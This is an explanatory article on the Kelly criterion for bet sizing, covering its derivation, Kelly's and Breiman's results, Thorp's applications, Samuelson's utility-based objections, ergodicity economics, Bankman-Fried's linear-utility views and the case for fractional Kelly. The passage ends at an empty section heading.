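# The Kelly criterion: sizing bets by expected log wealth

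## What is the Kelly criterion, and where did it come from?

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much money to stake on a bet when the odds are favourable. A bettor who follows it stakes the share of current wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after the bet. That share is the Kelly fraction, f. John L. Kelly Jr., a physicist at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, published the idea in 1956. The mathematician Edward Thorp applied it to blackjack in the early 1960s and then to the financial markets, where many fund managers now use some version of it.

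A simple game shows what the rule does. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor can repeatedly bet on it at even money. A dollar on heads wins a dollar with probability 0.6 and loses a dollar with probability 0.4, so the expected profit per dollar staked, called the bettor's edge, is 20 cents. Because the edge is positive, every extra dollar staked adds to expected wealth, and a bettor who cares only about expected wealth will stake everything on every flip. Expected wealth then grows by a factor of 1.2 per flip, or about 6.2 over ten flips. But the bettor has only a 0.6% chance, about 1 in 165, of getting ten heads in a row and ending with 1,024 times the starting sum. Any other result leaves the bettor with nothing.

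Betting a small flat amount avoids ruin but makes little use of the player's advantage. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Lynn considers a player who starts with $100 and bets $1 on each of 300 flips. This player almost certainly survives and expects to make $60. A player who instead bets 20% of current wealth on each flip finishes with about $42,000 if the flips produce the typical 180 heads.

### Deriving the rule

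Suppose the bettor stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on every flip. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses in n flips, a starting wealth of V₀ has become

Vₙ = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average per flip:

(1/n) log(Vₙ/V₀) = (W/n) log(1 + f) + (L/n) log(1 − f)

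The left-hand side is the growth rate, meaning the average change per bet in the natural logarithm of wealth. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins W/n settles down to the probability of winning, p, and the share of losses to 1 − p. The growth rate therefore settles down to

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The growth rate g is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet, so a bettor who maximises expected log wealth one bet at a time also maximises long-run growth. The slope of g is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It falls steadily as f rises and reaches zero at f = 2p − 1, so g has its only maximum there. For the 60% coin, this gives a stake of 20% and a growth rate of 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2.0% per flip.

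Expected wealth at that stake rises by 4% per flip, twice as fast as the typical player's wealth, because a few very lucky runs pull up the average. Above a stake of about 39%, expected wealth still rises because every bet has a positive edge, but the growth rate for this coin is negative. Wealth then tends to zero with probability one, as Thorp (2006) explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*.

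People do not find the 20% stake by instinct. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people with financial and quantitative training $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated 60% coin, with winnings capped at $250. Lynn reports that 28% of them went bust and only 21% reached the cap.

### Other odds, and prices

Most bets are not at even money. If a winning stake of one unit brings a profit of b units (net odds of b to 1), a win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf, and the same calculation gives

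f = p − (1 − p)/b

The stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing divided by the odds, so it can never exceed p. It can also be written as (bp − (1 − p))/b, which gamblers remember as "edge over odds". Lynn's example is a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, with a bookmaker paying 5 to 1. The edge is 0.2, as for the coin, but the Kelly fraction is only 4% because this bettor loses four times out of five.

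In a prediction market the odds take the form of a price. A contract pays 1 if some event happens and costs m, so a buyer risks m to gain 1 − m, and the net odds are (1 − m)/m. Putting these into the formula gives

f = (p − m)/(1 − m)

The numerator is the gap between the bettor's probability and the market's price, and the denominator is what that gap would be if the bettor were certain. The bettor therefore stakes a fifth of their bankroll when their probability is a fifth of the way from the price to certainty, and likewise for any other fraction. The 60% coin is a contract priced at 0.50, so the stake is 0.10/0.50, the familiar 20%. When p is below m, the bettor should back the other side, whose price is 1 − m, with a fraction (m − p)/m of their bankroll.

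### Kelly's gambler with a private wire

Kelly was working on a problem in information theory, not trying to help gamblers. His Bell Labs colleague Claude Shannon had founded the field in 1948. Shannon defined a rate of transmission for a noisy communication channel, and gave it meaning by proving that, with suitable coding, a sender can pass binary digits through the channel at that rate with as few errors as desired. Engineers had begun to use the same quantity where no coding was involved, for instance by designing radar detectors to maximise it. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) objected that this was unjustified without further analysis, and looked for a situation in which the rate would matter without coding.

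Kelly could have assigned a cost to every possible error, but he thought that approach too general to reveal anything specific to communication, since it can be used on nearly any human activity. He argued that a communication system is different because the person at the receiving end can profit from what comes through. So he imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams, early enough for him to bet at even money. If the wire is perfect, the gambler bets all he has and doubles his money every time, a return of 100% a week if there is one game a week.

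Now let the wire be noisy. In Kelly's notation p is the chance that a tip is wrong and q the chance that it is right, the reverse of the usual convention, in which p is the chance of winning. Keeping to the usual convention, a gambler whose tips are right with probability p faces the same game as the owner of a biased coin. He should bet 2p − 1 of his wealth on each tip. With logarithms to base 2, as Kelly took them, his best growth rate is

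G = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and this is exactly Shannon's rate of transmission for the channel. Before a tip arrives, an even contest holds one bit of uncertainty. A tip that is right 60% of the time leaves 0.971 bits, so the gambler has received 0.029 bits, and 0.029 is also his growth rate in doublings per bet. His money doubles about once every 34 games. In natural logarithms it is the same 2.0% per flip as before.

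Kelly titled an early draft "Information Theory and Gambling", but AT&T executives rejected the title, according to a review in American Scientist (2005). Under its final title, the paper drew a modest audience of information theorists, but economists did not notice it.

### Ignoring the posted odds

The second half of the paper deals with races of many runners. If the track takes no cut, so that the odds are consistent with some set of probabilities adding up to one, the gambler may as well bet his whole fortune on the race, since he can in effect hold money back by spreading some of it over all the runners in bets that cancel out. Let a be the share he bets on a given horse, p his probability that it wins, and α the total the track returns per dollar if it does. His growth rate is the sum over horses of p log(aα), which equals the sum of p log a plus the sum of p log α. The odds appear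 only in the second sum, which he cannot change. The first sum is largest when a equals p for every horse, so he maximizes his growth rate by dividing his money according to his own probabilities. In Kelly's words, he "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

This is consistent with the formulas for a single bet, in which the odds matter, because the bettor's net position changes with the odds even though his split stays fixed. With the coin at even money, the proportional bettor puts 60% of his wealth on heads and 40% on tails. Heads leaves him with 1.2 times his wealth and tails with 0.8 times, just as if he had bet 20% on heads and kept the rest. If the payouts change so that a dollar on heads returns $1.50 and a dollar on tails returns $3, he still splits his money 60 to 40, but heads now leaves him with 0.9 times his wealth and tails with 1.2 times, as if he had bet 10% on tails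 and kept the rest.

Kelly also found that any departure from fair odds helps his gambler, and that a private wire still adds exactly its transmission rate to his growth rate. The track's cut complicates this, because bets that cancel each other out now lose money. The gambler has to hold back some cash, and Kelly gave a procedure for choosing how much to keep and which horses to back. The procedure can include bets with a negative expected profit. Suppose three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the track returns $3, $3.20 and $2.50 per dollar bet on them. A bet on the second horse loses 4 cents per dollar on average. Kelly's procedure still puts about 12% of wealth on it, along with 31% on the first horse, because the second horse pays off in some of the races the first one loses. The extra bet raises the growth rate from about 5.9% to 7.6% per race.

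### What Kelly proved, and what Breiman added

Economists already had one reason to use the logarithm of wealth. A utility function gives the value a person sets on each level of wealth, and the person chooses the bet that maximises its expected value. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed a logarithmic utility function in 1738. Kelly denied that his rule had anything to do with the value his gambler placed on money. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week and forbade him to reinvest his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should maximise his expected profit instead. Paul Samuelson later questioned whether reinvestment alone is enough to recommend the rule to someone whose utility is not logarithmic.

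Kelly's theorem was fairly narrow. In a game that never ends, his gambler will with probability one get ahead and stay ahead of any rival who divides his money in different fixed proportions. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler weighed being broke against having a fortune, and that he had proved nothing about rivals who vary their stakes with time or past results. Popular accounts often leave this out. For example, the American Scientist review credits him with beating "any other strategy".

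The statistician Leo Breiman supplied the missing theorems in 1961 in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. He allowed the rival any strategy, including one that responds to everything that has happened so far. If the rival's expected gains in log wealth fall short of the Kelly bettor's by amounts that add up without limit, then with probability one the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. Breiman also proved that, in the limit as the wealth target grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's.

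Breiman's other main result concerns the ratio of the two fortunes, and *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later extended it to a much wider class of bets. The paper shows that after any number of bets, the expected value of the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's is at most one. This holds even for the all-in bettor on the 60% coin, whose expected wealth is far higher. After one flip, the ratio is 2/1.2 with probability 0.6 and zero otherwise, which averages to exactly one.

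These statements are mostly about the long run, and the best strategy can be very different when a bettor has to reach a target by a deadline. Thorp points out that turning $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money flips requires staking everything on every flip. With the 60% coin, this has a 0.6% chance of success, while a Kelly bettor has no chance of reaching the target. Breiman showed that for coin tossing, the Kelly bettor's disadvantage in such contests approaches zero as the number of flips grows.

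### Thorp at the tables and in the markets

Thorp was teaching mathematics at MIT when he worked out that blackjack was beatable. The odds depend on which cards remain in the deck, so a player who keeps count knows when they favor him. Thorp still needed to know how much to bet. In *Understanding the Kelly Criterion*, Thorp (2011) recalls that Shannon, who was also at MIT and had refereed Kelly's paper, pointed him to it in November 1960. Two months later Thorp announced his system to the American Mathematical Society in a talk called "Fortune's Formula". His book *Beat the Dealer* (1962) introduced gamblers to what he called "the Kelly gambling system", and he has used the name "Kelly criterion" since 1966.

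If every blackjack hand paid even money, a Kelly bettor would stake a percentage of the bankroll equal to the percentage edge. In practice the stake should be smaller, because naturals, doubled bets and split pairs make the payoffs more variable, and because players may have to make small bets on unfavourable decks to keep their seats. Thorp gives an example in which half the hands have a 51% chance of winning and half have 49%. A player who can sit out the bad hands should bet 2% of the bankroll on the good ones, but a player who must bet a third as much on bad hands as on good ones should bet only 1.2% on the good ones.

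From 1965 Thorp turned to warrants, securities that give their owner the right to buy a company's stock at a set price. He found many of them overpriced, and with the economist Sheen Kassouf he worked out how to sell them short while holding the stock as a hedge. An investment like this has a whole range of outcomes instead of two, and its owner can borrow to buy more. For prices that move in small steps, Thorp derives a growth rate of

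g(f) = r + f(μ − r) − σ²f²/2

where μ is the investment's expected yearly return, r the safe interest rate and σ the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. The gain from a larger holding rises in proportion to f, while the drag from volatility rises with its square. The best fraction is

f = (μ − r)/σ²

or excess return divided by variance. With an excess return of 5% and volatility of 20%, that is 0.05/0.04, or 125% of wealth: the investor borrows a quarter as much again as they own. The growth rate is then about 3.1 percentage points above the safe rate, compared with 3.0 for an investor who borrows nothing.

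The economist Robert Merton reached the same ratio in 1969 for an investor with logarithmic utility. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the ratio also approximates the Kelly fraction fairly well for ordinary bets, but only when the edge is small. It gives 20.8% for the 60% coin, where the true Kelly fraction is 20%, but 222% for a 90% coin, where the true fraction is 80%.

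In November 1969, Thorp started a fund based on these ideas with the stockbroker Jay Regan. They called it Convertible Hedge Associates and renamed it Princeton Newport Partners in 1974. It specialised in hedged pairs of securities, for which the Kelly fraction can be very large because the two sides cancel most of each other's risk. When AT&T broke up in 1983, the fund bought $330 million of the old company's shares and sold short $332.5 million of shares in its successors, which represented the same assets at a slightly higher price.

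The fund closed in 1988. By then its capital had grown from $1.4 million to $273 million, according to UCI Libraries' *Finding the Edge* (2019), an exhibition catalogue from the university where Thorp taught. Investors earned 15.1% a year after fees over 19 years, according to American Scientist. That rate would have multiplied the original capital about fifteenfold, so most of the growth must have come from new money. By May 1998, Thorp estimated his return over 28 and a half years, including later ventures, at roughly 20% a year, on about 1.25 million separate bets totaling $80 billion. Such a long run is hard to attribute to luck. It is even harder to tell how much the Kelly criterion contributed, because the profits depended first on finding mispriced securities, and no other fund made the same trades with different bet sizes.

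## Should someone without logarithmic utility bet Kelly?

The economist Paul Samuelson argued that someone without logarithmic utility should not bet Kelly. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he accepted that over a long series of bets the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to finish richer than someone who bets differently. But the Kelly bettor can still have lower expected utility, because a few very rare outcomes can outweigh all the ordinary ones if the bettor values them highly enough. Samuelson showed that for a whole family of utility functions, Kelly's rule is the wrong choice however many bets are made, and never even becomes a good approximation to the right one.

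Samuelson made the point again in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), a three-page paper in words of one syllable. He conceded that, as the number of plays grows, the Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he did not think this was a reason to change his tastes.

### The 60% coin with other utility functions

Samuelson's family consists of the utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. Relative risk aversion, R, measures how sharply the value of extra money falls as wealth grows. It is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility, and above 1 for more cautious people. When R is not 1, the utility of wealth w is w^(1−R)/(1 − R). On a coin at even money, a bettor with this utility function does best by staking the same share of wealth on every flip, namely the f that satisfies

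(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/R)

Setting R = 1 gives the Kelly fraction, 2p − 1. On the 60% coin, a bettor with square-root utility (R = 0.5) stakes 38% of wealth, and a bettor with R = 2 stakes 10%.

| Bettor | Stake | Growth rate per flip | $100 after 300 flips, 180 of them heads | Expected wealth after 300 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.5 (square root) | 38% | 0.1% | $137 | $452 billion |
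| R = 1 (logarithm) | 20% | 2.0% | $42,000 | $12.9 million |
| R = 2 | 10% | 1.5% | $9,400 | $40,000 |

After 300 flips the Kelly bettor has about a 96% chance of being richer than the square-root bettor, and the chance keeps rising with more flips. But the square-root bettor would be worse off switching to Kelly. Under square-root utility, staking 38% is as good as a guaranteed gain of 4% per flip, while staking 20% is only as good as a guaranteed 3%, and the gap grows with more flips. The bettor with R = 2 gains nothing from Kelly betting on this coin. Their utility is −1/w, and after one flip at the Kelly stake the expected value of 1/w is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, the same as if they had not bet.

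Samuelson used the same three types in letters to the finance scholar William Ziemba, who describes the letters in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (2016). He called them Tom (square root), Dick (logarithm) and Harriet (−1/w), and offered them a stock that turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents with equal probability. Tom puts everything into the stock, Dick half, and Harriet two-ninths. If Dick persuades Harriet to copy him, she is worse off by her own standards, as if she had thrown away part of her savings. Repeating the investment any number of times does not reduce the harm.

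### How rare runs decide the matter

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that, over a long horizon, a bettor with constant R chooses the same stake as a Kelly bettor who is wrong about the coin's chance of heads. (This Samuelson is Larry, an economist at Yale.) On the 60% coin, the square-root bettor acts like a Kelly bettor who believes the chance is 69%, and the bettor with R = 2 acts like one who believes it is 55%.

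The square-root bettor and the cautious bettor both judge the coin correctly, but their stakes differ from Kelly's because unusual runs dominate their expected utility. The chance of getting at least 69% heads in 300 flips is only about 1 in 1,300, but wealth in those runs is so large that they supply most of the square-root bettor's expected utility. For the cautious bettor, unlucky runs dominate. These lucky and unlucky runs become rarer with more flips, but they still determine each bettor's best stake. Typical runs determine the best stake only when utility is logarithmic.

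This supports Paul Samuelson's mathematics, but it also shows how strange the preferences he was defending are. According to Eden and colleagues, given enough flips, a bettor with constant R will refuse to give up even a tiny fixed share of wealth per flip to learn the number of heads in advance. The bettor already bets on the one frequency that matters to them, so the forecast adds almost nothing. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should care so much about rare events.

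### What Kelly's defenders concede

Kelly had conceded that in a game of fixed length, the right stake depends on how the gambler values money. Every real investor stops at some point, so this concession applies to all of Samuelson's examples.

Ziemba agrees that Kelly betting maximises expected utility only for a logarithmic utility function, and that a long series of favourable bets can still end in a heavy loss, as his own simulations show. He denies that Kelly's supporters ever claimed otherwise. The economist Michael Stutzer suggested to him that Samuelson had been answering a conjecture in a 1959 article by Henry Latané, and that later readers wrongly applied the criticism to everyone else. Ziemba complains that investors avoided the Kelly criterion because of Samuelson's eminence, without knowing what his objections were. In 2011 the fund manager Fidelity asked Ziemba to explain them.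 He defends the rule on the practical grounds that it has worked for investors who make many bets and want long-run growth.

Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, drew a more precise distinction, which Ziemba quotes. If a person's utility remains the same function of final wealth as the game gets longer, Samuelson is right, and the Kelly bettor's expected utility does not even approach the best available. If utility is instead a fixed function of the growth rate achieved, Kelly's rule is the best one in the limit. But the second assumption is an odd description of most savers, because what they can spend in retirement depends on their final wealth.

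### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters rejects the framework in which Samuelson posed the question. His research programme, ergodicity economics, takes its name from physics, where a quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes at one moment equals its average over time along a single path. Wealth in a compounding game is not ergodic. Suppose heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails removes 40%. The average over possible outcomes is a gain of 5% per flip, but a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% per flip, because one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Peters holds that individuals should maximise the average over time because they live through only one path.

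In the St Petersburg game, a prize doubles with each head until the first tail, so its expected value is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 with logarithmic utility, under which extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Peters's *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) argues that by choosing the logarithm, Bernoulli had unknowingly calculated the growth of wealth over time, so the logarithm is not a matter of preference. Peters also objects that a free choice of utility function can excuse reckless betting, and notes that Bernoulli had been willing to accept a square root as well.

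The right quantity to average depends on how a gamble repeats. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) distinguishes additive repetition, where each result adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on current wealth, from multiplicative repetition, where each result multiplies current wealth by some factor. A person should maximise expected wealth in the additive case and expected log wealth in the multiplicative case. Kelly's paper includes an early example of the additive case, in which a gambler may bet only a dollar a week.

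The economists Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied in 2020 that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity, because it covers single choices and not what happens over time. They also objected that Peters replaces people's preferences with long-run growth. In their counterexample, a person chooses once between a certain great loss and an almost certain gain that carries a negligible chance of an even greater loss. Maximising growth can favour the certain loss, which is hard to defend for a choice that will never recur. For example, if the greater loss is everything the person owns, the gamble's expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity, however small the chance of that loss.

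Peters's theory also predicts that people will become more averse to risk when gains and losses compound. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this in Copenhagen. Peters had no part in designing or running the experiment. Eighteen people came in on two days and received 1,000 kroner (about $155) at the start of each. They first watched a series of images, each of which changed their wealth in a fixed way. On one day an image added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other it multiplied their wealth by a factor between about a half and two. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles built from these images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters applied ten of their chosen gambles to their wealth.

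The theory predicts an R of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and the average increase per person was almost exactly 1. The theory fit less well on the 25 choices each day where linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. On the multiplicative day people preferred the logarithmic choice, as predicted, picking it 72% of the time. On the additive day they split almost evenly, although the theory predicts that they would favour the linear choice.

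Doctor, Wakker and Wang objected that the two days also differed in how hard the calculations were and how much uncertainty people faced, and that the analysis compared Peters's theory only with one-period versions of expected utility. Later work has answered part of this. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, this time including Peters, updated participants' wealth after every choice, registered their analysis in advance, and again found strong support for the predicted shift. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in Brussels and found that people under time pressure came closer to the growth-maximising choices than people without it.

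These results are hard to reconcile with the view that each person has the same attitude to risk in every setting. But Samuelson was asking what someone with given preferences ought to do, and the results do not answer that question.

### Can the case for Kelly avoid utility?

In a similar dispute on the web forum LessWrong in 2021, a contributor called SimonM argued that the Kelly criterion is about repeated bets and not only about logarithmic utility. Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that nearly every good argument for the rule assumes logarithmic utility at some point.

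Demski pointed out that repeated betting alone does not give someone without logarithmic utility a reason to bet Kelly. If bets are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so a person with linear utility maximises expected wealth by maximising it on each bet separately, and stakes everything every time. He had hoped to show that the prospect of many future bets pushes most people towards logarithmic behaviour, whatever they want the money for. But the economist Jan Mossin had proved in the 1960s that bettors with constant R can also treat each bet as if it were the last, so their stakes never move towards Kelly's.

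Demski was also unimpressed that Kelly betting maximises the median result in the long run. A person who cared only about the median would ignore anything that happened in the worst 49% of cases. His example is a fair coin that returns three times the stake on heads. A player who starts with $100 and stakes half their wealth on each of 100 flips ends with $100 if there are exactly 50 heads, $400 if there is one more, and $25 if there is one fewer. Planning only for the typical run ignores those last two results, which are almost as likely and average $212.50.

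He accepted one argument that does not need logarithmic utility, SimonM's claim that no other strategy beats Kelly's more than half the time. The claim is not quite right, because on the 60% coin, a bettor who stakes 21% on the first flip and 20% on every later one finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever the first flip is heads, which is 60% of the time. But the lead is less than 1% of wealth, and any bettor who always stakes a clearly different share will almost surely fall behind.

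Another contributor defended the rule without appealing to utility. Kelly betting makes people almost certain to end up richer than if they had staked a different share on the same bets, and someone may simply want that. A person who does have a utility function should maximise it and ignore Kelly. Demski argued that people find Kelly's recommendations sensible and staking everything mad, which suggests that their utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear. He still thought Kelly a decent rule of thumb. The two sides agree on the mathematics and on what a person with a known utility function should do, but they disagree about whether people without one should want to be almost certain of ending up richer.

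### Bankman-Fried and linear utility

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said his utility function was close to linear. He was a prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In a December 2020 Twitter thread, quoted in Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, he imagined a person with $100,000 and one chance to make a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. Kelly's formula gives a stake of about $10,000, but Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000.

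His reason was that he planned to give the money away. One person soon runs out of things to buy, but problems such as malaria and climate change could absorb trillions of dollars. He therefore proposed valuing wealth W by log(W + $1 trillion), which is nearly linear when W is much less than $1 trillion. Winning a billion dollars reduces the value of the next dollar by only 0.1%.

But for a single bet this good, that formula gives a stake of the whole $100,000, not $50,000. Bankman-Fried held back half because someone who loses everything can never bet again. That risk doesn't justify a smaller stake if utility is linear and the bets are independent. The same thread begins with a 75% coin at even money, where the Kelly stake is half the bettor's wealth. Ten bets at that stake multiply expected wealth by 9, while ten bets of everything multiply it by 58, even though the all-in bettor has only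 a 6% chance of avoiding ruin. Holding money back makes sense if later bets can take only limited sums, or if being broke does other harm, but in either case utility is no longer linear.

He also exaggerated the danger of his own stake, warning that someone who kept betting much more than $10,000 at a time would probably "blow out". Repeatedly staking half of current wealth on such a bet would still make a typical bettor rich, with a growth rate of about 0.23 per bet, compared with 0.60 at Kelly's stake.

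A reply on LessWrong argued that he should have compared his wealth with the whole pool of donations, not with the cost of solving the world's problems. If donors want their combined funds to grow as reliably as possible, each should treat that pool as the bankroll. Someone who owns a tiny share of it can bet almost as if utility were linear, but has to become more careful as that share grows. If a donor has $10 billion and everyone else has $100 billion between them, the donor should stake at most $2.2 billion, or 2% of the pool, on a 51% chance of doubling the stake.

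Constantin's main objection is that large donations have diminishing returns. Twice as much money may buy twice as many mosquito nets, but billions of dollars have to go to many projects, and a sensible donor funds the best ones first. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's own foundation, supported many small and new organisations, which cannot absorb unlimited money. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point about lobbying, where the first dollar pays for the best lobbyists and the ten-billionth pays for incompetent ones. This is a strong reply because it accepts that a donor should maximise expected good and denies only that good is proportional to money.

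Constantin goes further and argues that all-in betting looks best only because of outcomes with probability zero. As a commenter on her essay noted, this is wrong, because such outcomes add nothing to an expected value. After any finite number of bets, the probability of having won every bet is small but positive, and all of the all-in bettor's expected wealth comes from that outcome.

Bankman-Fried accepted an extreme version of this gamble in a podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen offered a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the new Earths could not interact with the old one. When Cowen suggested that this was a sure way to end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might also lead to "an enormously valuable existence".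 After ten rounds, there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing is left. The expected number of Earths is 1.22, so linear utility favours playing.

Some effective altruists answered that a second Earth is worth less than the first, or that creating a life does not make up for destroying one. Others said that nobody has the right to make such a bet on behalf of everyone else. Linear utility also leads to problems in the St Petersburg game, where a ticket has infinite expected value. A person with linear utility who had just won a prize, however large, would pay to exchange it for a new ticket.

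Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm Alameda Research, described the same attitude at his trial in New York in 2023. She testified that he had said he would flip a coin that might destroy the world, so long as winning made the world more than twice as good. The jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. His appetite for risk may help explain how FTX's losses became so large, but his crime was to take customers' money and lie about it. Customers' deposits are not part of a bettor's bankroll under any theory of bet sizing, linear or logarithmic.

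## Why do most practitioners bet less than full Kelly?

Most people who use the Kelly criterion prefer to stake about half of what it recommends, judging by Thorp's experience and what blackjack players told him. Anyone with relative risk aversion above 1 has a reason to stake less. A smaller stake can also make sense for someone who only wants the fastest growth, because they may have overestimated their edge.

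### The growth curve

On the 60% coin, a stake of 10% gives a growth rate of 1.50% per flip, about three-quarters of what the Kelly stake gives. A 30% stake, which is above the Kelly stake, gives 1.47%, slightly less than the 10% stake, with swings three times as large. At 40% the growth rate is −0.24%, and a player who gets the typical 180 heads in 300 flips turns $100 into $48.

When the edge is small, a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly fraction gets about c(2 − c) times the best growth rate. Thorp gives a similar approximation for drawdowns. The chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of the starting sum is

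x^(2/c − 1)

At full Kelly, the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting money is x, so the chance of ever being down to half is one half. At half Kelly, the chance is x³, which is one in eight for a fall to half.

| Stake | Share of best growth rate | Chance of ever halving the starting money | Chance of doubling it before halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |
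| Half Kelly | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| Full Kelly | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 1.5 times Kelly | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| Double Kelly | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Falls from a later peak are much more common than falls below the starting sum. On the 60% coin, three tails in a row cost a Kelly bettor almost half their money and a half-Kelly bettor 27%. Such a run happens about once every 24 flips, as SimonM points out in the LessWrong post *Never Go Full Kelly*.

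Even a long series of very good bets can end badly. Ziemba describes a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986, in which a gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. The odds range from evens to 5 to 1, and the Kelly stakes from 14% of wealth down to 2.8%. They ran it 1,000 times:

| | Median final wealth | Worst result | Runs that did not end ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
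| Full Kelly | 17,269 | 18 | 130 |
| Half Kelly | 8,043 | 145 | 46 |

In a later set of 2,000 runs, the full-Kelly gambler finished with more than 100 times the starting money in 479 runs, and the half-Kelly gambler in only 50. The three-quarters-Kelly gambler reached ten times the starting money in 1,185 runs, slightly more than the full-Kelly gambler's 1,175. The gambler in these simulations knows the exact probability of winning every bet, which real gamblers seldom do.

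### Overestimating the edge

Suppose a bettor believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. They stake 20% of their wealth when they should stake 10%, and their wealth stops growing. At the right stake it would have grown by 0.5% per flip.

Thorp expects overestimates of the edge to be more common in the stock market. An investor who searches past data for a profitable pattern will find some that arose by chance, and a real pattern attracts other investors, who compete the profit away. Even in blackjack, where the probabilities can be calculated, players get tired and make mistakes. When Thorp tested a friend's sports betting system in 1994 with $50,000, they deliberately used low estimates of their edge. They made $123,000 in 101 days of betting, compared with an expected profit of about $89,000.

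A small chance of disaster can also greatly reduce the Kelly stake. *Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) considers a stock with a 60% chance of rising by a quarter and a 40% chance of falling by a quarter. The Kelly stake is 80% of wealth, but a 1% chance that the stock becomes worthless reduces it to a little under 50%. Borrowing increases the danger. Thorp used rough estimates of the return and volatility of Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway to calculate a Kelly stake of 6.2 times an investor's wealth. The calculation assumes that prices never jump, but at that level of borrowing a sudden fall of just over 16% would wipe out the investor, and the S&P 500 index fell 23% in one day in October 1987.

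Some practitioners stake so little that doubts about the edge can't be the whole explanation. Ziemba cites the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who estimated that an investment in Stewart Enterprises had an 80% chance of at least doubling over two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake is 97.5%, but Pabrai invested 10%. The odds alone would justify a 10% stake if they were something like a 55% chance of doubling his money and a 45% chance of losing it. Ziemba's other explanations include Pabrai's competing uses for the money.

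### How much to shrink the stake

Even a bettor whose estimates are right on average should stake less than they suggest. For a small edge at even money, a bettor who stakes s when the true Kelly fraction is f has a growth rate of about fs − s²/2. Let the bettor's estimate of f be unbiased, with an error whose standard deviation is σ, and let them stake k times the estimate. Their average growth rate is then

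kf² − k²(f² + σ²)/2

Errors cancel out in the first term, because it depends on the average stake. They do not cancel in the second, which depends on the average squared stake. The best multiplier is

k = f²/(f² + σ²)

If the true Kelly fraction is 10% and the typical error is 10 points, k is one half. This is the case for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time when the bettor's estimate of that chance is off by about 5 points in either direction. Staking full Kelly on each estimate gives no growth on average. Staking half gives 0.25% per flip, half of what the bettor would earn if they knew the exact chance of heads.

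Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, worked out this kind of correction without assuming a small edge. They proved that some shrinking is always best if the bettor can back either side, and found that it improved results in simulations and on tennis betting data. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* recalculates one of their examples, an even-money bet with a 70% chance of winning. The best stake is about half Kelly if estimates of that chance are typically off by 20 points, and close to full Kelly if they are typically off by 5. The small-edge formula gives 50% and 94% of full Kelly, so it works well even with this large edge. Its main drawback is that it contains the true f, which the bettor has to guess.

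### Demski's objection

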